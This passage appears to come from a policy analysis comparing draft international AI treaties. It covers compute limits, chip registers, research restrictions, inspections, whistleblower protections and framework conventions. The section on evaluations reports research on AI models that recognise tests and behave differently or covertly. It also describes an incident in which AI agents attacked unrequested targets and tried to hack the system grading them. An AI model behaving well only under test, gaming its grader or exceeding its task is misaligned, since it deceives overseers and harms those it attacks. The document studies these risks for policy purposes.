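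More compute also does not guarantee a better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Compute limits can also cover systems that nobody considers a step towards superintelligence. Epoch AI believes that the video generators Sora and Veo 2 each took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The MIRI agreement addresses such cases by letting its technical agency exempt activities it considers safe.

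Outsiders can seldom measure compute precisely. Epoch AI treats its best estimates as accurate within a factor of three and its most speculative ones within a factor of 30. A training run estimated at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be legal, and proving that a run slightly exceeded the limit would require the developer's records or access to its chips.

These objections suggest that a compute limit works best for a few years and against developers who use known methods. They do not favour a pure capability ban, because a test of capabilities comes only after training, when the dangerous model would already exist. Scher and colleagues mention the debate over whether compute thresholds are appropriate but do not discuss it fully, although much of their agreement depends on the answer.

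### Models trained before a treaty

By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. The drafts treat these models very differently. The 2023 draft prohibits the possession and use of any system above the limit, with no exception for older ones, so states would have to shut down most leading AI services and make owners delete their copies of the models.

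A government could enforce this against a company that keeps its model on its own servers. It would have little chance with open models, because their developers publish the parameters and no treaty could recall all the copies. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that anyone can download, modify and fine-tune the model.

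MIRI accepts that people will keep using existing models but tries to stop them from making large improvements to them. Its draft treaty counts further training of these models as post-training, so it would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP. Without this rule, a company could add almost 10²⁴ FLOP of training to its best existing model.

Scher and colleagues' own numbers give reason to doubt their view that preventing such modifications is feasible. The largest cluster exempt from monitoring, 16 H100s, is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Such a cluster could reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days at top speed, or in about six months at a more realistic 40% of top speed. It could not hold the largest models in memory, but it could train smaller ones that are still above the limit, such as gpt-oss-120B. The training would be illegal, but inspectors would have no routine way to notice it.

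A second gap comes from counting each run separately. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. Under the MIRI texts, this could count as one run or many. Articles II and IV contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer could try to divide a large project into runs that are each legal.

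A developer could also use a model from before the treaty to write training data for a smaller successor. Writing data does not change a model's parameters, so it is not a training run under the MIRI definition, and only the successor's own training would count. The agreement's administrators could leave this method off the whitelist of approved techniques for runs above 10²² FLOP.

### Whether a halt can still come in time

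Scher and colleagues argue that the world must stop "before dangerous AI systems have been trained". A training limit has no effect on a model that already exists. If using such a model could cause a catastrophe, a treaty would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures than they propose. They argue the same about AI that can substantially automate AI development, because it could find more efficient methods that offset limits on hardware.

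Developers already use AI heavily for this purpose. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about every month. In November it estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. These figures measure use and capacity, not how much AI speeds up research. "Substantially" also has no agreed meaning. Still, use on this scale makes it hard to argue that models able to automate much of AI development are far off, and the MIRI agreement's case for leaving use unrestricted depends on such models not existing yet.

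A treaty that took effect now would therefore probably need a clause on use. The 2023 draft has one, but it would prohibit any use of nearly all leading models. A narrower clause could forbid using AI to develop better AI. Inspectors would struggle to enforce it because they would have to distinguish agents improving training methods from agents writing ordinary software, and both mostly produce code. The training limit would still be useful in the meantime, since it would stop developers from applying better methods at full scale.

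A clause on use would also have to come soon. While the most capable models run only on their developers' servers, a government can require the developers to refuse certain work. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If the gap is similar for AI research, anyone with enough chips could run models as capable as today's best by the middle of 2027, and no company would be able to refuse their requests.

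## Supervised training and conditional pauses

The drafts allow training below the level at which they ban it, subject to conditions. The MIRI agreement requires approval from the United States and China for each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The 2023 compute-cap draft leaves supervision to national regulators. The conditional treaty has no fixed ban, so developers could train models of any size until auditors found the risks unacceptable.

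### The approval procedure in Article IV

Suppose Brazil has joined the MIRI agreement, and a Brazilian university wants to train a Portuguese-language model with 4 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The run would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is five times the level at which supervision begins, though 1/200 of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Before training starts, Brazil must report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that runs the agreement from day to day. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Agency staff may look at the data only under supervision, either at the university or through a secure system. Scher and colleagues added these protections with health records, bank data and trade secrets in mind. If the staff get too little access, the agency can refuse the run.

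American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility then check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, the agency's list of approved techniques. The draft does not include a first version of this list, which could be long because AI methods include model architectures, ways of selecting data and ways of dividing work among chips. The list also helps to detect cheating, since an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

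Inspectors from both countries must approve the training run in writing. Either side may refuse or demand changes, and Article IV doesn't set a deadline or require reasons. Unlike in the book draft, the run can't proceed if either side doesn't respond.

Once training begins, the agency may monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, including the finished version. The university may make small changes to its procedure if the agency has approved them in advance. If the agency sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe.

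| Step | Who acts | Can the US or China stop the run alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Brazil reports, the agency reviews | Probably, since each can veto the agency's decisions |
| Check of methods | US and Chinese inspectors | Yes, and each can veto additions to the list |
| Written approval | US and Chinese inspectors | Yes |
| Training and checkpoints | The university, monitored by the agency | No |
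| Order to pause | The agency | No, and each can veto the order |
| Decision to resume | The agency | Yes, by vetoing it |

The veto therefore lets either country block a rival's training run before it starts, and protect its own run once it is under way by vetoing an order to pause. Article IV does not say whether inspectors may withdraw their approval, and negotiators could close much of this gap by letting them do so.

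A pause would also have to come quickly. The university's run would take about 36 days on 16 H100s but little more than a day on 512, under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed.

Articles X and XIII may also conflict over checkpoints. Under Article XIII, parties will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but Article X requires the agency to give the United States and China everything it receives that is relevant to compliance. A company with a valuable model would want to know which rule prevails.

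### Exemptions

The agency can exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity its Director-General considers safe, though either country can veto an exemption. Safety evaluations need an exemption because testers sometimes train a model further to find out how dangerous it could be. For training runs below the ban's threshold, an exemption can create a presumption that the agency will approve them. An exemption can also permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight.

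A developer might try to present a general model as a medical one. Article VIII leaves applied research unrestricted only if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities, but Article IV does not repeat this test. It is also unclear whether a presumption of approval replaces the inspectors' signatures or only the agency's consent.

### National supervision in the 2023 draft

Under the 2023 compute-cap draft, published in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), the university would deal only with Brazilian regulators and would have to show that it was following "appropriate regulations and safeguards". The draft's examples include information security, probabilistic risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. Because these are only examples, both Brazil and another country could comply with the treaty even if Brazil required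 an outside audit and the other country accepted a developer's own risk assessment.

This supervision covers use as well as development, so a hospital that used the finished model would also have to show safeguards. States must also prepare and regularly test emergency plans to halt dangerous training or cut off access to a model.

These terms are easier to accept than MIRI's because no foreign government could block the run, but they give other countries little assurance. A state that wanted its companies to win a race could write lenient rules, and the parties promise only to negotiate about admitting independent evaluators.

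### The terms of the conditional treaty

The conditional treaty began as a 2024 article in *Time*. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes the treaty as based on "if-then commitments", which take effect only if an AI system turns out to have certain dangerous capabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended such commitments in *Science*. Scholefield and Barten, two of the three people who wrote the treaty, work at the Observatory, a nonprofit.

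Their 2025 paper with Martin, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, gives the provisions in full. A compute threshold would determine which models the treaty covers, but the paper does not propose a number. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and decide how to count compute, and could add other measures. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and would need both the United States and China as parties.

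Developers above the threshold would face three kinds of audit:

- Model audits consist of evaluations, which are tests of what a model can and tends to do, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Safety institutes or other public bodies would carry out some of the evaluations during development, with access to at least part of the model's inner workings.
- Security audits check whether outsiders could steal the model or its code.
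- Governance audits examine how a company manages risk and whether it has a "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry for putting safety first.

Accredited private firms could do the security and governance audits. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a stated level. As an example of such a level, the paper cites the US nuclear regulator's goal that reactor core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. It is hard to see how a developer could calculate a similar figure for losing control of an AI system.

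The clause on pauses is unclear about what should happen if tests are inconclusive. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse. But states have to ensure a pause only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable. If the institutes can reach neither conclusion, the first phrase would suggest a pause, but the second would let training continue.

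Under the 2024 article, signatories would have begun a pause once AI in general came "too close to loss of control". The 2025 provisions pause only the model that an institute has found dangerous, so a competitor with a similar model could carry on until its own audit. They do not specify what would end a pause.

Institutes might also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so they would have to accept each other's results. The United States, for example, would have to rely on a Chinese body's findings about Chinese models, and China on an American body's findings about American ones. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five organisations that together did similar work.

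### Agreement and disagreement among earlier proposals

Scholefield, Martin and Barten based these terms on their review of earlier proposals. They found wide support for using compute thresholds as a first filter and revising them regularly as methods improve. The proposals also tended to start supervision at lower compute levels than existing laws such as the EU's AI Act, which uses 10²⁵ FLOP. Many required protection against theft, and many made continued work on a model depend on evaluation results.

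The proposals differed on compute thresholds and on whether anyone should build the largest models. TAISC would reserve some of these models for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban even larger ones. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty bans models above 10²⁴ FLOP, but in another paper from 2023 they would let a multinational consortium build them. Robert Trager and colleagues, who proposed an international body to certify states, suggested only a threshold for supervision.

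| Proposal | Supervision above | Only a joint laboratory above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | — |
| TAISC | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | — | — |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | — | — |
| CIGI proposal | — | "Tolerable" risk | "Unacceptable" risk, until adequate safeguards exist |
| Conditional treaty | Level set by safety institutes | No joint laboratory | No fixed level |

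Among the table's proposals that set a numerical threshold, only Miotti and Wasil's would cover the Brazilian run. The conditional treaty avoids this dispute by letting the institutes set the threshold. It also allows no exemption for a joint laboratory, so an international project would face the same audits as a company.

Another disagreement was about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, a researcher quoted in the review, assumes that governments will need proof of danger before they intervene, and wants tests clear enough to persuade them. One example is a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as in other high-risk industries, but concede that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. The gap in the conditional treaty's pause clause reflects this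 unresolved disagreement.

### Whether evaluations can support a pause

The review itself quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Researchers have since studied another difficulty, which is that models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest.

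There is experimental evidence that some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, although recognition alone does not prove that a model will do so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which a model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation and less often when they introduced reasoning about being tested.

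The effect of suspecting a test varies. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of AI control of robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Yet suspicion did not seem to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a test, then went ahead anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites findings that the effects differ between models in both size and direction. It also covers models that recognise a test without saying so. An auditor who reads only their reasoning would miss this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

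An auditor therefore cannot apply a standard correction to the results. Access to a model's internals would help, because researchers have found signs of test awareness there and have changed models' behaviour by altering them. This supports the conditional treaty's requirement for such access, but even with it, a good result would not prove that a model is safe.

Evaluations are better at revealing danger than at proving safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in which AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. An institute could reasonably order a pause on such evidence. If the treaty required proof of danger, it would stop models that misbehaved openly but could miss one that behaved well only during tests. If it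 required proof of safety, few large models could pass today, and the treaty would work much like a ban.

The security and governance audits do not depend on a model's behaviour, but a careful company can still train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues would rather fix a limit in advance. They also argue that waiting would let chips spread and give states time to build secret facilities.

### Whether a condition makes a treaty easier to sign

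A conditional treaty requires less at the start than a halt, for which Scher and colleagues concede the political will is missing. Support for slowing down has also grown. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants companies to take time to make models safe and to have outside evaluators working inside the companies, but he does not want to halt training. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call in September 2026, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

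This is some evidence that companies would accept a slower pace, but it does not show that states would sign a treaty with a power to pause. One reader of Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* doubted that leading countries would give up an advantage, and compared the problem to persuading large polluters to cut carbon emissions. According to the paper itself, a treaty may require the public and policymakers to see the risk differently, and people may respond only after concrete harm.

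Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a condition that relies less on tests. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two countries should agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause. Some signs, such as sharp progress towards dangerous biological capabilities, would still require evaluations. Inspectors could look for others in a company's records, even if its models behaved perfectly under test. These include an unusual rise in computing use, rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and practices that make AI systems harder for people to oversee.

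Negotiators would need to decide how much growth counts as rapid. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI. If this pace already met the condition, the treaty would require a slowdown or pause on the day it took effect, and governments unwilling to sign a ban would have much the same reason to reject this treaty.

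## Clauses on chips, research and inspections

Articles V to X of the MIRI agreement set out how a state that stops its own companies from training large models could check whether its rivals have done the same. Articles V to VII put AI chips where inspectors can watch them. Articles VIII and IX limit research, which leaves fewer physical traces, and Article X covers whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and intelligence gathering.

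### Moving chips into monitored facilities

Article V applies to covered chip clusters, which are sets of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they share a site, their machines are linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, or they work together on one job. Three standard servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the article would affect few private individuals.

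Each party has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find all such clusters, bring them into facilities declared to the agency, and submit a register of their locations and chips. It must update the register every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. Broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction, because someone could repair them in secret.

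Owners would keep their chips. The owner of a large data centre would normally leave it where it is and admit inspectors. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The 120-day deadline in Article V does not match the timetable in Scher and colleagues' appendix. They expect authorities to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. For clusters of 16 to 100, they allow two years. A state that followed this timetable exactly would probably be in breach of the article on day 121. Negotiators could write the stages into the article, though longer deadlines would give states more time to hide chips.

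Small clusters take longer because they are hard to find. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city and needs transmission lines visible in satellite images. A cluster of 16 draws only about 11 kilowatts. To find clusters this small, authorities would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians and payments to owners who come forward. Many smuggled chips would be missing from official sales records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even the lower figure would be enough for 6,250 exempt clusters of 16.

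### What an unmonitored cluster can do

Sixteen H100s perform up to 1.58 × 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations a second. The middle column shows how long they would take to reach the agreement's thresholds at half that speed, which is realistic for training.

| Threshold | Time with 16-bit arithmetic | Time with 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: report the run and get approval | 15 days | 7 days |
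| 10²³ FLOP: post-training banned above this | 146 days | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP: all training banned above this | 4 years | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s perform twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Each 8-bit operation counts in full under the agreement, so the cluster reaches every threshold in half the time.

At either speed, a developer could not practically use such a cluster to break the main ban, because the cluster would have to run without interruption for two to four years. It could still reach the lower limit on post-training.

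In a week or two, the cluster could complete a training run above the reporting threshold, which Article IV requires the state to report in advance. That duty applies whatever the cluster's size, but nobody routinely visits clusters below the size threshold, so the agency would probably learn of the run only from the developer or an informant. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because they think training on that scale probably poses little risk.

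Several exempt clusters working together would be a more serious problem. Ten of them, costing about $5 million in 2025, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months with 16-bit arithmetic if the connections between them caused no delays. The treaty would treat them as a single covered cluster because they shared one job, but inspectors would have no obvious way to notice that they were working together. Slow connections make this kind of training inefficient, and the treaty restricts research on distributed training to keep it inefficient.

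Lowering the threshold to eight H100-equivalents would help somewhat, as it would double all the times in the table. Scher (2025) described a draft with that threshold in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the agreement came out. The agency could propose going back to eight, but it would then have to find even smaller clusters.

### Production, sales and use

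Article VI requires the agency to monitor new AI chips from the factory to the data centre, including the separate production of their memory. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The agency must authorise every sale, and would normally approve sales of chips between parties and refuse sales to non-parties. Sales of chipmaking machines carry no presumption of approval, even between parties, because a state could build up a chip industry under the treaty and then leave. The Executive Council may also cap the number of AI chips produced each year.

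These duties look feasible because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them. In the 2025 talk, Scher guessed that about three factories make all the processors for AI chips. China's growing chip industry is an exception, so Chinese plants would have to admit inspectors too. Taiwan might be unable to join as a state, but Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

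Articles V and VI are not fully consistent. Under Article VI, the agency tracks all new AI chips "until they are installed in declared CCCs" (covered chip clusters), which suggests that every new chip must go to a monitored facility. But Article V lets anyone keep a small number of chips elsewhere and calls only for "reasonable efforts" by parties to monitor sales. If Article VI took precedence, a university could not replace the chips in its small cluster, and the unmonitored stock would shrink as old chips wore out. That would gradually close the gap in the reporting duty, but it would also end most private ownership of small clusters.

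Article VII covers how chips in declared facilities are used. Owners must accept continuous checks, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and devices on the chips. Some methods rely on the fact that large training runs need fast connections between groups of chips, which process different data and then exchange updates to the model. Answering users' questions takes far less communication between groups. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 64 chips and allow only slow links between them. They could also have the owner declare what the chips computed, then repeat a small sample on other machines and compare the results.

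If the agency still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors verify that the chips stay off. This fallback means the duty can be checked with today's technology, but it could shut down services that the treaty is supposed to allow. The United States and China could each veto such a decision. The agency may also use more automated checks and fewer foreign visits at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might find this unfair.

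### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues think a compute limit would fail if research continued freely, because better methods could eventually make it possible to train dangerous models on ordinary computers. They think monitoring people's home computers might be impossible, and they consider it morally undesirable. A single advance can also greatly reduce the computation needed. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. Researchers might even find an approach that needs few AI chips, which the rules on chips would hardly affect.

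Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

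The exemption for applied research covers fields such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling.

The agency's Research Controls division decides which restricted research is "controlled" and which is "banned". Scientists may do controlled research if their state monitors it and makes it available for review. Parties must prevent banned research and may not fund, teach or publish it. The article does not assign any of the four kinds to either class, so a state would ratify it without knowing exactly what it prohibits. Every party sends a representative to the division, but the United States and China can veto its decisions. The agency's Director-General can also change the boundaries immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

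Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" would cause disputes. A method that saves 20% of training compute hardly seems dramatic, but five such methods together would save about two thirds.

The MIRI book draft was broader. Its Article VIII, on the website If Anyone Builds It, restricts any improvement in the efficiency of "AI development, deployment, or use" and all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. A programmer who made a chatbot cheaper to run would be doing restricted research under that text but probably not under the agreement. The agreement's narrower wording is easier to defend to scientists, but it leaves more to the division's judgement.

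To enforce these limits, Article IX requires each party to have a national agency that keeps in touch with researchers, punishes violations and offers a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and the international agency may monitor where researchers work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so the number of people monitored would depend heavily on how widely the division chose to monitor.

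Monitoring chips would catch only some forbidden research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, which is half the size of the largest exempt cluster. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a secret team would eventually want more chips. If it tried to use a monitored data centre, inspectors reviewing the code could notice an unfamiliar method. Scher also expects a ban to deter most people, and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative.

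### Objections to the research limits

Many scientists would object to any treaty that lets officials decide what they may study or publish. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they argue that it is necessary in practice because progress towards superintelligence will continue as long as people work on it. They hope to leave nearly all research outside AI unrestricted.

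Some countries might also be unable to enact such limits. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and whether this violates the right to free speech remains unsettled. *Restricting Dangerous Research* recounts a discouraging example, in which American export rules classed encryption software as a munition and would have kept foreign students out of a class taught by a professor named Junger. Junger won in court in 2000, and the government dropped most of the restrictions the same year. A treaty with nearly worldwide membership would avoid one weakness of those controls, which left researchers abroad free to continue, but the constitutional problem would remain.

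Another objection is that governments could abuse monitoring powers. The methods Scher considers for checking research include monitoring software on work computers, bans on personal devices in offices, lie detectors and sting operations. He warns that, without adequate safeguards, governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. They add that governments already conduct surveillance and restrict nuclear research, and that multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse.

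The comparison with an uncontrolled race is reasonable, but the articles include few of these safeguards. Article IX calls for proportionate penalties and confidentiality, and allows a researcher's home state to oversee interviews. This oversight might protect a scientist from foreign inspectors but not from the home government. Researchers can ask the division to clarify or change a category, but the draft gives them no right of appeal. A drafter could add one, along with a ban on using the information for any other purpose.

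### Whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence

Article X protects employees, suppliers, public officials and others who report hidden chips, secret training or other violations in good faith. Parties may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for it, and contracts cannot oblige them to stay silent. Parties also offer asylum and safe travel to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum probably matters most, because a government running a secret project would be unlikely to protect an official who exposed it.

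The draft does not promise whistleblowers money. Scher and colleagues fear that rewards could look like paying citizens to defect, though Scher himself is more open to them. He cites the US securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Two clauses of Article X conflict. The agency must protect whistleblowers' identities, but it may not "filter or withhold information" from the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese data centre to the agency, a literal reading would require it to send the report, including the engineer's name, to the Chinese government. Anonymous reporting would reduce the danger, but small details can identify a source. Negotiators would need to exempt whistleblowers' identities from the duty to share.

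Parties with credible information about dangerous AI activities may request a challenge inspection. The Executive Council must approve it by consensus, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own sites. After approval, the host state has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. This would make it hard to remove servers, but the host could still erase data. The agency helps the host and the requesting state choose inspectors in advance, and both states must accept them.

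Each party has to accept only 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the number. This could be too few. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting all aluminium smelters, because a smelter's heavy use of electricity could disguise a data centre. In a country with many smelters, these visits alone might use up the year's limit, unless they counted as routine monitoring under Article V.

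Because either power can block inspections at home, the other would depend on its own intelligence. Article X provides for this by having both run independent verification efforts. It also forbids parties to interfere with each other's "national technical means", an arms-control term for satellites and other remote sensing. The agreement's definition also includes cyber capabilities. Read literally, the clause might require a party to leave its networks open to foreign hackers looking for violations. The clause covers only methods consistent with international law, but states disagree about what that law permits in cyberspace.

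### Lighter clauses in the 2023 draft

The 2023 compute-cap draft would require much less. States would report the amount and location of their own "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the draft sets no number for "large". States would recognise that this reporting must allow outsiders to verify declared sites and detect secret ones, but nobody would have a right to visit either. Until states negotiated the promised protocol for independent evaluators, a state could omit a data centre from its list and no other party could demand to inspect it.

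The clause on whistleblowers is similarly brief. States must set up "appropriate protections", but the draft does not mention asylum, secrecy agreements or relatives. The draft also does not restrict research, although it defines "algorithmic improvement" and its clause on reviewing the thresholds notes that dangerous systems will need less compute over time.

The draft has two useful provisions that the MIRI agreement lacks. One requires states to test their emergency plans. A state must show, for example, that it can stop a training run before or immediately after it crosses the banned level. Foreign observers would make these tests more convincing, but the draft does not provide for any.

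The other provision creates a hotline between national leaders, and a similar channel through which AI developers must share evidence of danger. A hotline could help a government explain a suspicious event before others reacted, though it cannot prove compliance. Scher and colleagues recommend a US–Chinese hotline as an early step but do not include one in their treaty articles.

### Which duties states could check today

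Some checks on chips could begin before any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be in place within about a year to support US export controls. These would check whether chips have stayed where they should be, who is using them and for what. They could also help monitor an international agreement. But export controls concern chips that leave the United States, and China would want the same assurance about chips that stay there.

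Technical studies also leave political obstacles unresolved. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce agreements that rely on control of hardware. It assesses only the technical feasibility of these methods, not the legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, and does not cover consumer graphics cards.

| Duty | Could states check it today? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
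| Declare clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Yes | Access to sensitive sites |
| Declare clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents | Only in part | Little power use, smuggled chips |
| Track new chips | Largely | Access to factories in Taiwan and China |
| Use declared chips only for permitted work | Yes, if owners admit inspectors or switch chips off | Reliable remote checks do not exist yet |
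| Keep known organisations out of banned research | In part | No settled definition of banned research |
| Prevent secret research | Poorly | Many experiments need few chips |

Remote checks could eventually replace many resident inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure monitoring devices for chips, and fitting them to existing chips could take another year or two. In June 2026 Scher still listed checks on chip use among the methods that need substantial research. States could use whistleblower channels, interviews and intelligence gathering much sooner. They could also require several employees of each high-risk organisation to sign statements that it is doing no banned research, though this would not stop a determined cheat.

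Scher considers the hardest problem to be a data centre that inspectors do not know about. At present, a hidden project also needs skilled researchers, any of whom might talk. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a hidden project would need only computing power, and interviews and whistleblowers would reveal much less.

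## Framework conventions and their protocols

A framework convention leaves specific duties to later protocols, and each state decides separately whether to join each one. The UN's 1992 climate convention, for example, set a general aim, and rich countries accepted binding emission targets only later, under the Kyoto Protocol. The MIRI agreement instead puts its compute limits, chip registers and inspection rights into one text, and a state accepts all of them when it ratifies.

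In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, examine whether this design would suit AI. They write that a framework convention normally sets objectives, imposes broad commitments on its parties, and creates bodies to continue the negotiations, usually a conference of the parties and a secretariat. A typical commitment obliges states to take "measures" or develop policies towards the treaty's aims. Even a vague commitment binds them from the day the convention enters into force, whether or not other parties meet their own commitments. Usually only parties to the convention can join its protocols.

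The Council of Europe's treaty is also called a framework convention, but Villalobos and Maas mean a different kind. States outside the original group can join the European treaty only if its parties agree unanimously, and many of these states may not want to join because they had little part in writing it.

### The CIGI proposal

The most developed plan for a global version is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian think tank CIGI. It suggests a convention whose overall objective is "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI on behalf of all humanity. The three narrower aims under this objective are to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks, and make legitimate decisions about its future.

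The third aim is unusual among the treaty texts. Cass-Beggs and colleagues object that a few people in a handful of companies now decide whether to build AI that far surpasses human abilities, although everyone would bear the risk. They want a representative process for that decision and for later ones, such as when to hand critical systems over to AI and what rights AI systems should have if they gain moral standing.

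The convention's principles would include cooperation, inclusivity, equity, proportionality, effectiveness, preparedness and adaptability. Most of these words are too general to settle a dispute. A principle with more legal content requires joint action to be strong enough to achieve the convention's aims while infringing on state sovereignty as little as possible. In a dispute over foreign inspectors, supporters could cite the first requirement and opponents the second.

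At first the only new institution would be a Conference of the Parties. The convention would also provide for reviewing how states implement it, encouraging compliance and resolving disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would leave any further bodies to the protocols so that states can agree on the convention quickly. They list nine possible protocols.

| Aim | Possible protocol | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
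| Share benefits | Access | Give people everywhere safe AI tools and the skills to use them |
| Share benefits | Global public goods | Use AI to produce goods that benefit all countries |
| Share benefits | Benefit sharing | Distribute the gains from AI fairly |
| Reduce risks | Public safety | Prevent catastrophes from weaponised or uncontrolled AI |
| Reduce risks | Concentration | Prevent a few actors from gaining too much power through control of AI |
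| Reduce risks | Manipulation | Protect freedom of thought from extremely persuasive AI |
| Reduce risks | Military | Reduce global risks from military use |
| Make legitimate decisions | Future decisions | Decide on AI developments that affect all humanity |
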